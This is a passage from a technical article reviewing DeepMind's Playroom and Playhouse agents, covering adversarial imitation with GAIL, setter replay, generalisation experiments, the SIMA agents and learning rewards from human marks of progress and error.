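| The robot in its grip, above the bed | 3% | 1% | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| The middle of the room | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
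| A bare wall, close up | 1% | 9% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The agent's reward is highest in situations that people reach more often than it does. As it learns to carry the robot to the bed, the reward for doing so falls towards 0.69, so the reward function changes throughout training. If the agent reached every situation as often as people do, D would be 0.5 everywhere and the reward would no longer favour any behaviour.

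Ho and Ermon showed that, with the best discriminator, this procedure reduces the difference between the agent's and the expert's distributions of situations and actions, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation among several agents, still describes GAIL this way.

The Playroom team used the game of Go to explain why a reward can teach more than copying. An agent that copies recorded games may reach a losing position that appears in none of them. An agent rewarded for winning can learn to recover by trial and error. GAIL gives only part of this benefit because it rewards the agent for resembling people. Recordings of human mistakes, such as lifting the wrong toy, also train the discriminator as examples of human play.

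### Leaving the actions to cloning

Ho and Ermon's discriminator received both the situation and the action. The Playroom team gave its discriminator only the situation. This works because the distribution over both is a product,

ρ(s, a) = ρ(s) · π(a | s),

where ρ(s) measures how often the player is in situation s and π(a | s) is the policy. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) uses the same split to train agents from recordings of states without actions. In the Playroom, cloning could already teach π(a | s), since the recordings contained people's actions. GAIL had only to bring the agent into the right situations. The team wrote that this simplified the discriminator's inputs and was enough for its purposes.

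A player sees only part of the room, so the discriminator received a sequence of images and text covering about one second as a substitute for the full situation. It could judge whether that second looked like a person carrying out the instruction, but it could not take into account which toy the solver had picked up ten seconds earlier.

The reinforcement learning was similarly short-sighted. The agent took 15 actions a second and the discount factor was 0.9, so a reward one second away counted for about a fifth of its value and a reward ten seconds away for less than a millionth. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach the agent to cross the room towards a toy only if the discriminator also rewarded the steps along the route.

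### Meaningless pixels

A discriminator can separate people from agents by details unrelated to the task. Each Playroom image contains 20,736 numbers, and the team knew of no earlier work that had applied GAIL to inputs as large as its sequences of images and text. The team gave the example of a discriminator that memorises the exact shade of a patch of pixels in one human recording. If the reward depends on that shade, the agent cannot increase its reward by behaving better.

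*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) argues that this problem grows as the agent improves. At first, the discriminator can identify the agent by its poor behaviour. Once the agent behaves more like the expert, the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant differences, such as lighting or the starting positions of objects. In the paper's simulations, a robot arm trained with GAIL learned to lift a block but failed when two more blocks were present.

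*SeMAIL* (2023) includes an extreme case in which the agent and the expert performed the same task in front of different video backgrounds. The discriminator gave the agent a probability near zero whatever it did, so the agent received almost no useful reward.

The first of the Playroom team's two remedies was image augmentation. Before an image reached the discriminator, the software cropped it at random and applied two changes chosen at random from a set of rotations, shears and shifts. A person would still recognise the scene, but the exact pixels differed each time.

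The second was the matching loss, which the team applied only to human recordings. They gave it a weight of 1 and the loss for telling people from agents a weight of 0.01, so matching had the most influence on what the network learned to represent.

Augmentation does not remove a consistent difference between the two sets of images. If every human recording were slightly brighter than every agent episode, rotating the images would not change that. Żołna and colleagues therefore also trained the discriminator to be unable to tell expert frames from agent frames at the start of episodes, before either had done anything relevant. With this constraint, and with agent episodes cut short once the agent began to succeed, their agents reached expert level on four manipulation tasks where ordinary GAIL had failed.

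The Playroom team's discriminator still overfit at times. When it gave low probabilities to human recordings held out from training, the agent usually behaved badly afterward.

### The white robot and an impossible request

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* includes a small test of whether the discriminator used the instruction. The team plotted the reward at each moment of the episode with the white robot. The reward rose at several points, notably when the solver found the robot and when it put the robot on the bed.

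The team then ran the discriminator on the same video with a different colour in the instruction. The paper's text gives the new colour as red and notes that the room contained no red robot, but the caption gives it as blue. The reward stayed low for most of the episode. It was high at the beginning with both instructions, because a solver waiting for an instruction looks much the same whether a person or an agent controls it.

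The images were identical, so the words must have caused the drop in reward. This is good evidence that the discriminator had learned more than coincidental patterns in the pixels, but it is only one episode, and the matching loss trains a network to detect mismatches like a wrong colour. The test doesn't show whether the reward would also have fallen if the instruction had been to put the white robot under the bed.

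### One network in both roles

GAIL needs an agent that acts, and a solver needs instructions to act usefully. Reinforcement learning requires millions of moments of experience, too many for people to type the instructions, so the team had the agent write them. In interactive training, two copies of the same network entered a newly generated room. One received a random prompt, looked around and typed an instruction. The other, the solver, tried to carry it out, and the discriminator scored its views together with the instruction.

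The setter copy invented tasks in place of a person, and the discriminator's reward replaced a person's approval. The two copies shared weights, but reinforcement learning used only the solver's episodes. The network learned to be a setter from cloning and the object-in-view loss.

Throughout this training, the network also kept learning to copy human recordings. Each update combined 192 recorded sequences with 192 sequences from the agent's own play. To produce enough play, the team ran 2,000 processes with four copies of the Playroom each, or 8,000 rooms at a time. This training required no human participation beyond the original recordings.

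The setter was the weak point because early in training it could barely use language. It asked for things that were not in the room, and the solver learned nothing from those episodes. The problem partly remained after training, when about 69% of the coloured objects the setter mentioned were present, compared with 66% for agents trained without GAIL and 87% for people. GAIL could hardly have been expected to help the setter much more, since it did not train the setter's behaviour directly.

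### Replaying a human setter

To give the solver better instructions, the team replaced the setter agent with a recording of a human setter in half of the episodes, a method they called setter replay. The software rebuilt the room from a human language game and replayed the human setter's movements and words step by step, while the agent acted freely as solver.

Setter replay may also have made it harder for the discriminator to tell human recordings from agent episodes by memorising the rooms. When the agent plays in newly generated rooms, a memorised wall colour or arrangement of toys is enough to identify a human recording. When the agent also plays in the recorded rooms, those details appear in both human and agent episodes. The team did not test this explanation.

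Replay is limited because the recorded setter cannot react. If the solver asks which of two trains to bring, it gets no answer. If it brings the wrong one, the setter does not correct it, and the setter may walk away just as the solver arrives. The solver can practise carrying out a request but cannot learn that asking a question gets a useful reply. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that replay limits practice to situations the team has already recorded. Like the Standardised Test Suite, replay would be impractical with a physical robot.

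### Putting an object on the bed

Before reporting on the full language games, the team compared its training methods on the simple task of putting a named object on the bed, using the 40,498 successful human episodes. A coded check counted how often each agent put the right object there, but no agent trained on it.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| GAIL with the auxiliary losses, no cloning | Never improved on its random starting behaviour |
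| Cloning only | Put objects on the bed, apparently chosen at random |
| Cloning and GAIL | Reasonable |
| Cloning and the auxiliary losses | As good as cloning and GAIL, or better |
| Cloning, GAIL and the auxiliary losses | Best |

The team concluded that GAIL was better at adjusting an existing behavioural prior than at learning one from scratch. This is probably because an agent moving at random is easy to tell from a person. The discriminator's output D is then close to zero wherever the agent goes, so all random movements get about the same low reward. The agent also had no recorded actions to copy, because the discriminator compared only situations, not actions.

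Ho and Ermon's agents started with random policies. On a simulated walking humanoid, they matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while cloning never exceeded 60% of expert performance. But the agents received measurements of a simulated body instead of video, and needed about as much practice as it had taken to train the expert on the true objective. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce the practice needed, which is close to what the Playroom team did by training with both losses at once.

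On the bed task, adding GAIL to cloning worked about as well as adding the auxiliary losses. Adding both worked better still, which suggests that they contribute different things. The team did not test the losses separately on the agent and the discriminator, so it could not determine how much the matching loss helped the discriminator.

### The success rates of the 2020 agents

The agents trained on the full language games ranked in much the same order. Raters watched videos of each agent acting as solver for replayed human setters, and of the same agent playing both roles. In these joint episodes, both the instruction and the response had to succeed. The last two columns show averages over the three movement tasks and the three question tasks in the scripted probes, respectively.

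| Training method | Solver success | Joint success | Movement probes | Question probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 20.12% | 10.38% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| With auxiliary losses | 37.28% | 23.59% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| With auxiliary losses and GAIL | 46.80% | 33.89% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| With auxiliary losses, GAIL and setter replay | 57.02% | 39.58% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

GAIL raised the solver's success by about 9.5 percentage points, and setter replay added another 10. With only two training runs per version, some of each gain could be luck, but the joint results and the movement probes are consistent with these gains.

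GAIL improved performance on the movement probes but had little effect on the question-answering probes. Walking to an object and lifting it gives the discriminator many views to judge, while an answer lasts only a moment. To tell a correct count of the toys from a wrong one, the discriminator would also need information about parts of the room that the last second of video did not show.

The video ratings may have favoured the agent with setter replay, because it faced recorded setters, as it had in training, though the recordings were different. Live sessions did not have this bias, and raters judged the same agent successful in 59.01% of live episodes (60.10% on instructions and 57.25% on questions), so its advantage did not depend on the setter being unable to react.

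The best agent's joint success rate of 39.58% is lower than its solver rate partly because the agent could fail as either setter or solver. Setting was the easier role. An agent without camera input gave an acceptable instruction 17.77% of the time but succeeded as a solver only 2.27% of the time, because a request can suit a room that the setter has not seen. Two copies of the best agent could often set a sensible task and complete it with no person involved, but most of their episodes still contained a mistake.

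### Why the 2021 result does not settle the matter

MIA, the 2021 agent, trained without a discriminator and never acted in the house while it learned. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* presents this as a simpler training procedure and does not report a problem with GAIL. This meant the team no longer needed a second network, a setter agent or thousands of simulated rooms for the agent to practise in.

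MIA beat a 2020 agent by 20% on the probe tasks when both had trained on the same recordings. That agent had the auxiliary losses but no GAIL, so the result does not compare MIA directly with the agents that had trained against a discriminator.

In a rough comparison of published scores over the six probes, the agent with GAIL averaged 0.52 and the agent with GAIL and setter replay averaged 0.57. If MIA's 20% gain is relative, MIA averaged about 0.53, level with the first agent and behind the second. If the gain is in percentage points, MIA averaged about 0.65 and beat both.

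Even the higher figure would not show that GAIL was useless, because MIA also had a finer image grid and produced eight sets of movements per observation, and either change might have helped an agent trained with GAIL too. The paper reports no version of MIA trained with a discriminator. The comparison shows at most that an agent could do well in the Playhouse without GAIL, since MIA succeeded in over 70% of live interactions without it.

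In 2022 the team used reinforcement learning again, bringing back setter replay with a reward learned from people's judgements of progress and error. This reward could favour a solver that succeeded over one that only acted like a human.

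## How far the agents went beyond their recordings

No matter how many instructions the recordings contained, a new user could ask for something else. The team wrote that its agents generalised, which can mean several things. An agent may recombine familiar parts, as when it lifts an orange duck after training on yellow ducks and orange balls. It may learn a new word from a few hours of demonstrations instead of thousands. Or it may handle an object or verb that its training never covered, without extra demonstrations.

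The team's experiments suggest that its agents could recombine what they had learned and pick up new things quickly. The agents could not handle new words without help, and later researchers addressed this in the same virtual house by using models already trained to connect images and words.

### The orange duck

In 2020 the team picked one combination of colour and object at random, the orange duck, and removed all 23,000 episodes whose room contained one, whether or not the setter had mentioned it. The team also kept orange ducks out of the rooms where the agent practised against the discriminator. Other orange objects and ducks of other colours stayed in.

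The team then trained an agent on the reduced data, using the auxiliary losses and GAIL, and gave it two tests. It was told to "Lift an orange duck" in rooms that also held ducks of other colours, and asked "What colour is the duck?" in rooms with a single orange duck. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that it did almost as well as an agent trained on all the data.

The lifting test is more convincing, because an agent that ignored the colour word would often have picked up the wrong duck. This kind of recombination is easy in the house, because the recordings show orange on many shapes and ducks in many colours. The object-in-view loss may have helped too, since averaging the vectors for "orange" and "duck" gave "orange duck" a sensible representation before the agent had seen one. The team tested only this combination, but expected similar results from others.

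### An eighth of the positioning data

A second experiment measured how much training on other tasks helps agents with a particular one. The team separated the recordings whose instruction contained "put", "position" or "place" from the rest. It trained agents on an eighth, a quarter, a half or all of these recordings, either alone or together with the recordings of other tasks, and scored them on the Position probe task.

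An agent trained on an eighth of the positioning data and all the other recordings reached 60% of the performance of an agent trained on all the data. An agent trained on that eighth alone reached 7%. The first agent also outperformed one trained on all the positioning data and nothing else.

This makes sense because putting a mug near the bed involves finding the mug, walking to it and grabbing it, which the lifting episodes already teach, so the positioning episodes have to add only carrying and letting go. The team found a similar benefit across its language games, where agents trained on all the prompts at once did at least as well as agents trained on a single prompt.

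### A drum and a new verb

In 2021 the team tested whether MIA could learn words that were missing from its recordings. They introduced a new object, a drum, and the verb "clear", as in clearing a table. People recorded demonstrations for each, and the team continued training MIA on these together with the original recordings.

MIA reached its final level at lifting drums and naming their colour with less than 12 hours of demonstrations, and near-optimal performance at clearing surfaces with about one hour. Before this extra training MIA could not clear a surface at all, and the team concluded that its agents "do not generalize zero-shot to new nouns or verbs", that is, without any examples.

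Twelve hours is as long as 144 full Playhouse episodes, or about 0.05% of the original training recordings. That is little recording time, but the computers also went through the original data again. The verb probably needed less data than the noun because clearing a table consists of movements MIA had already learned, while the network had to learn to recognise a drum's unfamiliar appearance from many angles.

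The experiment had no control agent that learned about drums from scratch, so it cannot show how much the earlier training helped. The positioning experiment is better evidence on that point.

### More recordings and larger networks

In 2020 DeepMind's team trained two kinds of agent on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and a half of the recordings, and compared them with agents trained on the full set. Each doubling of the data raised the average probe score by about the same amount. On the movement tasks, the agent trained with GAIL gained more from each doubling than the one trained without it.

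A constant gain per doubling of the data is encouraging, but each gain takes twice as much new data as the last. The full Playroom training set holds about 8,400 hours of play. To match the gain from the last doubling, the team would have had to record another 8,400 hours, and then 16,800 more for the next gain. The improvement must also level off eventually, because success rates cannot exceed 100%.

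In 2021 the team varied the size of the network as well, training versions of MIA with 5, 16, 56 and 121 million parameters. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports different effects on different measures:

| Measure | With more recordings | With a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out recordings | Fell clearly | Hardly changed |
| Scripted probe tasks | Improved | Improved |
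| Success with people | Improved | Improved |

Larger networks fitted their training recordings better at every dataset size, but they did not fit held-out recordings better. By contrast, earlier research had found that text-only language models improve smoothly with both data and network size. The team took the difference as a sign that it had too little data and that larger networks were partly memorising episodes. The language and matching losses supported this, because they showed rapid overfitting at every network size. The team recommended collecting more recordings before enlarging the network.

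The diagnosis is plausible, though the team could not test it without a larger dataset. The shortage of data was probably worst for language. The Playhouse setters typed four instructions of about eight words per episode, or roughly 10 million words in all, while language models learn from billions. Nearly three years of play therefore taught the agent much about movement but comparatively little about what words refer to.

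### Captions instead of demonstrations

In 2022, Yan and colleagues tested image captions as a cheaper source of language. They asked whether an agent could learn to handle a drum by learning to describe one. People wrote captions for 78,000 images from the Playhouse recordings, a tiny fraction of the total. The researchers removed every caption whose image showed a drum, then added back at most a few hundred.

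They trained a captioning network on these examples and on the uncaptioned frames. For a frame x without a caption, the network wrote its own caption y, and a second network tried to rebuild the image from that caption. Training increased

E[ln p(x | y)] − KL[q(y | x) ‖ p(y)],

where q(y | x) is the captioning network, p(x | y) is the probability that the rebuilding network gives to the original image, and p(y) comes from a language model trained on the human captions. The first term rewards captions that contain enough detail to reconstruct the scene. "A room" would score badly. The second term penalises captions that people would be unlikely to write, which stops the network from inventing a private code.

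With 585 drum captions, this network mentioned a drum in about 70% of the images that contained one, compared with just over 20% for a network trained only on the captioned images.

The researchers then froze the captioning network and used its captions while training an agent by cloning. The agent also learned to produce the caption of its current view and to minimize the matching loss, with captions in place of instructions. The researchers removed from the cloning data all 9,344 episodes with an instruction about drums.

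The agent could still lift drums and name their colour about 70% as well as an agent that had trained on those 9,344 episodes. With 150 drum captions instead of 585, it did about as well on colour questions and slightly worse at lifting. An agent without captions did poorly on both tasks.

The paper calls this zero-shot because the agent had no demonstrations with drums, but people had supplied the word "drum" at least 150 times, and drums still appeared in the background of the uncaptioned frames. The saving in human effort is also smaller than comparing 150 captions with 9,344 episodes suggests, since MIA had reached its final level with under 12 hours of drum demonstrations. The experiment does show that an agent can connect a name learned from still images to movements learned with other objects.

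### Names from a vision-language model

A year later, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, replaced the human captions with the output of Flamingo, a vision-language model trained on internet data. Such models take in images and text and produce text. Flamingo has 80 billion parameters, while the Playhouse agent had 57 million.

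The method uses hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever an agent did as if that had been its goal. The researchers trained an agent by cloning on the human Playhouse recordings, leaving out every episode that mentioned any of ten target words, such as "plane", "racket" and "banana". This agent could lift things but had not learned those names. They told it to "Lift an object" about 10,000 times in rooms with all ten objects, then showed Flamingo the last image of each attempt and asked what the object was. If Flamingo answered "a plane", they relabelled the attempt as an example of the instruction "Lift a plane". Finally, they trained the agent by cloning on the relabelled attempts.

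The agents could learn different words from the same attempts, depending on what the researchers asked Flamingo. In a second experiment with five objects in five colours, they asked it for the object's name and, separately, for its colour. The table gives the agents' success at lifting the requested object.

| Words to learn | Before relabelling | With Flamingo's labels | With perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
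| Names of ten objects | 7.1% | 64.4% | 97.9% |
| Names of five objects | 19.6% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Five colours | 18.4% | 80.6% | 99.5% |

Perfect labels from the simulator took the agent close to 100%, so the remaining errors were mostly due to Flamingo's answers, not a lack of practice.

Categories were harder. When asked whether an object was food or a toy, Flamingo often classed the simulated fruit as toy fruit, which was reasonable in a toy-like house but useless as a label. The agent trained on these labels succeeded 60.8% of the time, up from 46.0%. Giving Flamingo example images of two foods and two toys raised this to 82.8%. The method also taught the agent which objects an imaginary person, John Doe, liked. The agent succeeded 76.7% of the time when his tastes followed the division between food and toys, and 64.2% of the time when his likes were arbitrary, compared with 50% for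 guessing.

More accurate labels did not always make a better agent. When Flamingo received examples of the ten objects, the share of labels containing the right name rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the agent's success fell from 64.4% to 52.9%. The agent did worse because Flamingo's remaining errors tended to name another target object. Without examples, its errors were mostly irrelevant phrases, which did the agent little harm.

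Suppose one labeller gives the right name for 55 lifts in 100, another target's name for 5 and an irrelevant phrase for 40. Its accuracy is 55%, but its precision, the share of correct labels among those that name a target, is 55/60, or 92%. A labeller that gives 77 right names and 23 wrong ones is more accurate, but its precision is only 77%, so nearly a quarter of the targets it names are wrong. Across the objects and label sets, Sumers and colleagues found that precision had nearly ten times the effect of accuracy on the agent's success. Discarding the half of the labels in which Flamingo had least confidence raised the score of the agent trained with examples from 52.9% to 78.6%.

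Relabelling could only attach words to actions the agent already performed. The researchers tested only lifting and showed Flamingo only the final image, so the experiment gives no evidence that the method could teach a verb like "clear".

### SIMA: many worlds instead of one

Google DeepMind (2024) presented SIMA as a move from single games to a general agent that follows instructions, and trained it on recordings from a wider range of worlds. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* describes training on commercial games such as Goat Simulator 3 and the planet-exploration game No Man's Sky. The Playhouse remained among the training worlds, with better graphics and new activities such as cooking and painting.

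The researchers reused the setter and solver method, except that the two people shared one player's view instead of each having an avatar. In other recordings, one person played freely and someone added instructions to the video afterwards. The agent learned by behavioural cloning and produced eight actions at a time, as MIA did. Its image networks were pretrained on large collections of images and video. Most instructions were for tasks that took up to about ten seconds.

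SIMA also had a new way of making the agent pay attention to the instruction when it acts. The network computes its action scores twice, with and without the instruction, and combines them:

π_CFG = π(image, language) + λ(π(image, language) − π(image, ·)).

Here π stands for the scores that the network converts into probabilities, and λ is the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the scores with the instruction "turn left" are 2.2 for walking forward and 2.0 for turning left, and the scores without it are 2.6 and 1.5. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are 1.8 and 2.5, so the agent becomes more likely to turn. In the three research worlds, including the Playhouse, agents without this adjustment did noticeably worse.

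To test whether experience in one world helps in another, the researchers compared SIMA with specialists, each trained on a single world. On average, SIMA performed 67% better than the specialists. The researchers also trained agents on all the worlds but one and tested them in the one left out. These agents could follow general instructions such as "go down the hill", and could often grab an object by its colour, but they lacked skills specific to the new game. In Goat Simulator 3 such an agent matched the specialist overall, but the specialist had relatively few recordings of that game to learn from.

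Pretraining helped on average, though the benefit was statistically clear in only four of the seven worlds tested. In No Man's Sky, SIMA succeeded at 34% of a set of tasks, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for an agent that received no instructions. The judges failed any player or agent that did something irrelevant first.

### SIMA 2: a language model that learned to play

SIMA learned the meaning of instructions from scratch, so its vocabulary could not extend beyond the annotated recordings. For its successor, SIMA 2, the developers continued training Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model from Google's general-purpose Gemini family, on gameplay mixed with ordinary Gemini training data (SIMA Team, 2025). They found this mixture crucial for preserving the model's ability to converse and reason.

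Most of the gameplay data are recordings of people. In some, a setter watches and gives live instructions to a solver at the controls. The developers valued this method because the instruction comes before the action and causes it, while a description written afterwards may not match what the player intended.

Recordings of human play contain no written reasoning, so SIMA 2's developers had a larger Gemini model add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings. The developers included pauses, which the Playroom team had shortened, to teach the agent to stay still after finishing a task. SIMA 2 then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks where software could check whether it had succeeded.

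The Playhouse is one of SIMA 2's ten training worlds, which also include two other research environments and seven commercial games. The report shows SIMA 2's success there in a chart but gives no figure. The score came from coded checks, so it would not be comparable with MIA's live ratings. Averaged over the training worlds, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced players. Those players had the same time limits as the agent, as short as three seconds for some tasks, and did better without them.

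### Games it had never played

The developers trained SIMA 2 on no gameplay from ASKA, a Viking survival game, or from Minecraft, where they tested it on 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo set. The first SIMA completed two of the 50, and SIMA 2 completed 26 at least some of the time. In ASKA, the first SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up something beside it, while SIMA 2 could, for example, search for a campfire and recognise one when it appeared. These tests took place before SIMA 2 practised in ASKA with a Gemini model as judge.

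People with general gaming experience who were new to these games completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks on their first attempts. The developers warned against comparing these rates closely with the agent's, because people more often ran out of time and the agent more often explored badly.

"Unseen" here means that SIMA 2 had not been trained on playing the game. Gemini's training data probably included a lot of text and many pictures about Minecraft. ASKA is a better test because it became available only in June 2024. Even there, gathering wood, using menus and building are skills SIMA 2 had learned in other games, so most of the success is recombination on a larger scale. SIMA 2 got the names of things from Gemini but had to learn the movements through its own training. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only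 3.2% of the coded tasks in the training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%.

SIMA 2 came closest to doing something wholly new in The Gunk, a game in which the player clears slime with a suction tool that none of the training games had. It worked out from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it had to keep the mouse button pressed. With a person giving instructions, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game. This is a single example without a success rate, but the agent did use an unfamiliar tool without being shown how.

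Training the model to play games weakened some of its other abilities. Relative to the original Gemini model's scores, the fully trained SIMA 2's were 8.4% lower on a coding benchmark, 15.4% lower on mathematics and 19.5% lower on science questions. The developers called these losses minor, which understates the drop in science. Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025) also acknowledges that the agent has a short memory and struggles with long tasks and precise control.

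Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* also quotes him saying that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

SIMA 2's most realistic tests were in photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds on request. The agent could find its way to named places in these scenes. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor with sound and more advanced physics, which should allow harder tests. Google DeepMind has a separate model for physical robots that also turns images and language into actions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) presented the latest version as the laboratory's most capable.

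## Turning human marks of progress and error into a reward

In 2022, DeepMind gave one reason for moving beyond imitation, which was that an agent that copies people gives equal weight to every moment of a recording. To act efficiently, an agent needs an objective and must master the moments that matter for it. The team had always planned to get that objective from human judgements, so it had to decide which judgements to collect and how to turn them into a number.

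### Scores, comparisons and marks

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classify the kinds of feedback people can give. In a critique, a person judges or scores one piece of behaviour. In a comparison, the person chooses the better of two. In inter-temporal feedback, the person compares different moments of a single episode.

Scores are hard to give consistently because they depend on an unstated baseline. An attempt that earns a 7 from one rater may earn a 5 from another, or from the same rater a month later, once the agents have improved. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of annotating robot videos, using 12 annotators and 100 recordings. Scoring progress numerically took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76% of the work without revision. Marking the stretches where the robot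 did badly took 1.4 minutes, and reviewers accepted 90%.

When a person compares two outputs, each serves as a baseline for the other, which is why Christiano and colleagues used comparisons in 2017 and why developers of language models adopted them. A language model can answer the same prompt twice, and a person can compare the answers. Two interactions in the Playhouse are rarely this easy to compare. In one, the solver might fetch the right tissue roll and then miscount the chairs. In another, with a different house and setter, it might build half a tower. The team called this an "apples vs. oranges" problem.

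The team asked people to judge moments within one episode, which share a house, a setter and usually an instruction, because separate episodes are hard to match. Even if the same house is restored and the setter tries to repeat the conversation, it diverges as soon as the solver does something different, and a physical robot's surroundings are hard to reset. Because the judgements never rank one episode against another, they cannot show that a tidy success was better than a messy one.

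A recent experiment supports the choice. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added human-checked judgements to a robot reward model trained on successful recordings. On four simulated tasks, adding comparisons between moments of the same episode raised the robot's average success over training from 19.6% to 36.7%. Comparisons between whole episodes gave 19.4%.

### Two keys and a drawn curve

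People had been teaching agents with simple signals for years. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns to predict the person's signal and takes the action it predicts will be rated highest. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The other learning methods tested cleared at most five by then, although the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games.

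A TAMER agent does not plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer already takes the long-term effects of an action into account. They also ignored periods without feedback, since a trainer who presses nothing may be distracted or satisfied. In a driving task with an action every 150 milliseconds, trainers could not label single actions, so the software spread each key press over the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

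A decade later, in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, another DeepMind group (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) had annotators draw a curve of a robot arm's progress as they moved through a video of it. Annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better, but their curves often differed in overall scale. The group therefore trained a network to rank the moments and discarded most of the scale. If the curve rose by more than 0.2 between two frames of an episode, the network's score had to rise by at least 0.1. A further term in the training loss pushed the score of a finished task above 0.9.

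The robot succeeded in 80% of ordinary trials at lifting a green object, with 894 sketched episodes, and in 60% at stacking it on a red one, with 1,201. Each task needed its own reward network. Cabi and colleagues noted that sketching suits tasks in which people can reliably compare two moments, but would work poorly for cyclic movements such as walking.

The 2022 work was early but not the first of its kind. Training on the order of moments within an episode goes back at least to Cabi and colleagues. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the Playroom team with introducing inter-temporal preferences, in which a model interprets people's marks as preferences between moments, but they also describe a 2018 method in which people divided an episode into good and bad parts. The Playroom team broadened the approach by training one reward model to evaluate any request or question people came up with in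 the house, whereas each of the networks Cabi and colleagues trained for a robot arm evaluated one fixed task.

### Three kinds of episode

The marks came from three kinds of recording. People playing with people provided long stretches of good behaviour, and people playing with an agent trained by imitation provided its typical successes and failures. In the third kind, two people joined one agent. One acted as setter, and the other, the co-pilot, watched from the solver's viewpoint. When the agent clearly failed, the co-pilot took over the avatar, finished the task and handed control back. Researchers call this arrangement shared control or shared autonomy.

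While the co-pilot steered, the software blocked the agent's actions and fed the agent the co-pilot's actions as if they were its own, so the agent's memory matched what the avatar had done when the agent resumed control. Each recording also stored who was in control at each moment, and the team used these takeovers to find hard situations for its Standardised Test Suite.

Shared control, like the DAgger method, gathers corrections where the agent is weakest, but the co-pilot only has to act when something goes wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the person and the task. Bad corrections matter most for methods that copy them. The Playroom's reward model learned from raters' marks on the episodes, so a rater could mark a co-pilot's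 bad correction as an error.

Later work has made more use of takeovers. *BlenDAgger* (Smith and Sun, 2026) mixed the person's commands with the robot's during a correction. On two real tasks, the resulting robots did at least 30 percentage points better on their own than robots trained on full takeovers. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used the timing of the takeover as a signal. If a person takes the controls, things were probably getting worse just before, and the corrected path is better than the one the robot had planned. This gives two kinds of comparison, one between successive moments before the takeover and one between the two paths. With 876 corrections by 120 people, the first kind was good for predicting when people would step in, and the second was good for inferring their goal. The Playroom team had the same information in its control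 flags but relied on explicit marks.

### Five million marks

Raters watched the episodes afterwards, through the solver's view and with the dialogue alongside. They moved the mouse left or right to run the video backwards or forwards, and clicked to mark a moment as positive or negative. Because they could go back, they avoided the reaction-time problem that TAMER trainers had.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the guidance given to raters. A positive mark meant that the solver had completed an instruction or come closer to completing it, and a negative mark meant that it had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant to the instruction. For "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each deserved a positive mark, while picking up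 something else, going into a different room or knocking things over deserved a negative one. Raters also marked everything the solver said as right or wrong.

The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per five-minute episode. Most episodes had a single rater, with an average of 1.2 raters per episode, so there were usually no second rater's marks to offset one person's misreading. Random mistakes should largely average out over so many episodes, but a habit that most raters shared would not.

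### From a choice between two moments to a loss

The team called its model the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model, or IBT. The second half of the name comes from a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a utility, U, and that a person prefers option B to option A with probability

P(B preferred to A) = σ(U(B) − U(A)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, and a utility lead of 1.2 gives 0.77. Christiano and colleagues applied the same formula to pairs of clips. In IBT, A and B are two points in one episode. U(x≤ₜ) is the output of a network given everything the solver saw and heard up to moment t, including the instruction.

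A positive mark between an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂ counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. The training procedure takes pairs of moments from an episode, computes their utilities u₁ and u₂, and applies a loss that depends on the marks between them:

| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(u₂ − u₁) |
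| Only negative | −ln σ(u₁ − u₂) |
| None | C(u₂ − u₁)² |
| Both kinds | The pair is left out |

This version is from the paper's appendix, which gives pseudocode for training. The formula in the main text swaps the two utilities and has no minus sign. Maximising it would teach the model to prefer the worse moment, while minimising it would teach the right order but could let the loss fall without limit as the utilities moved apart.

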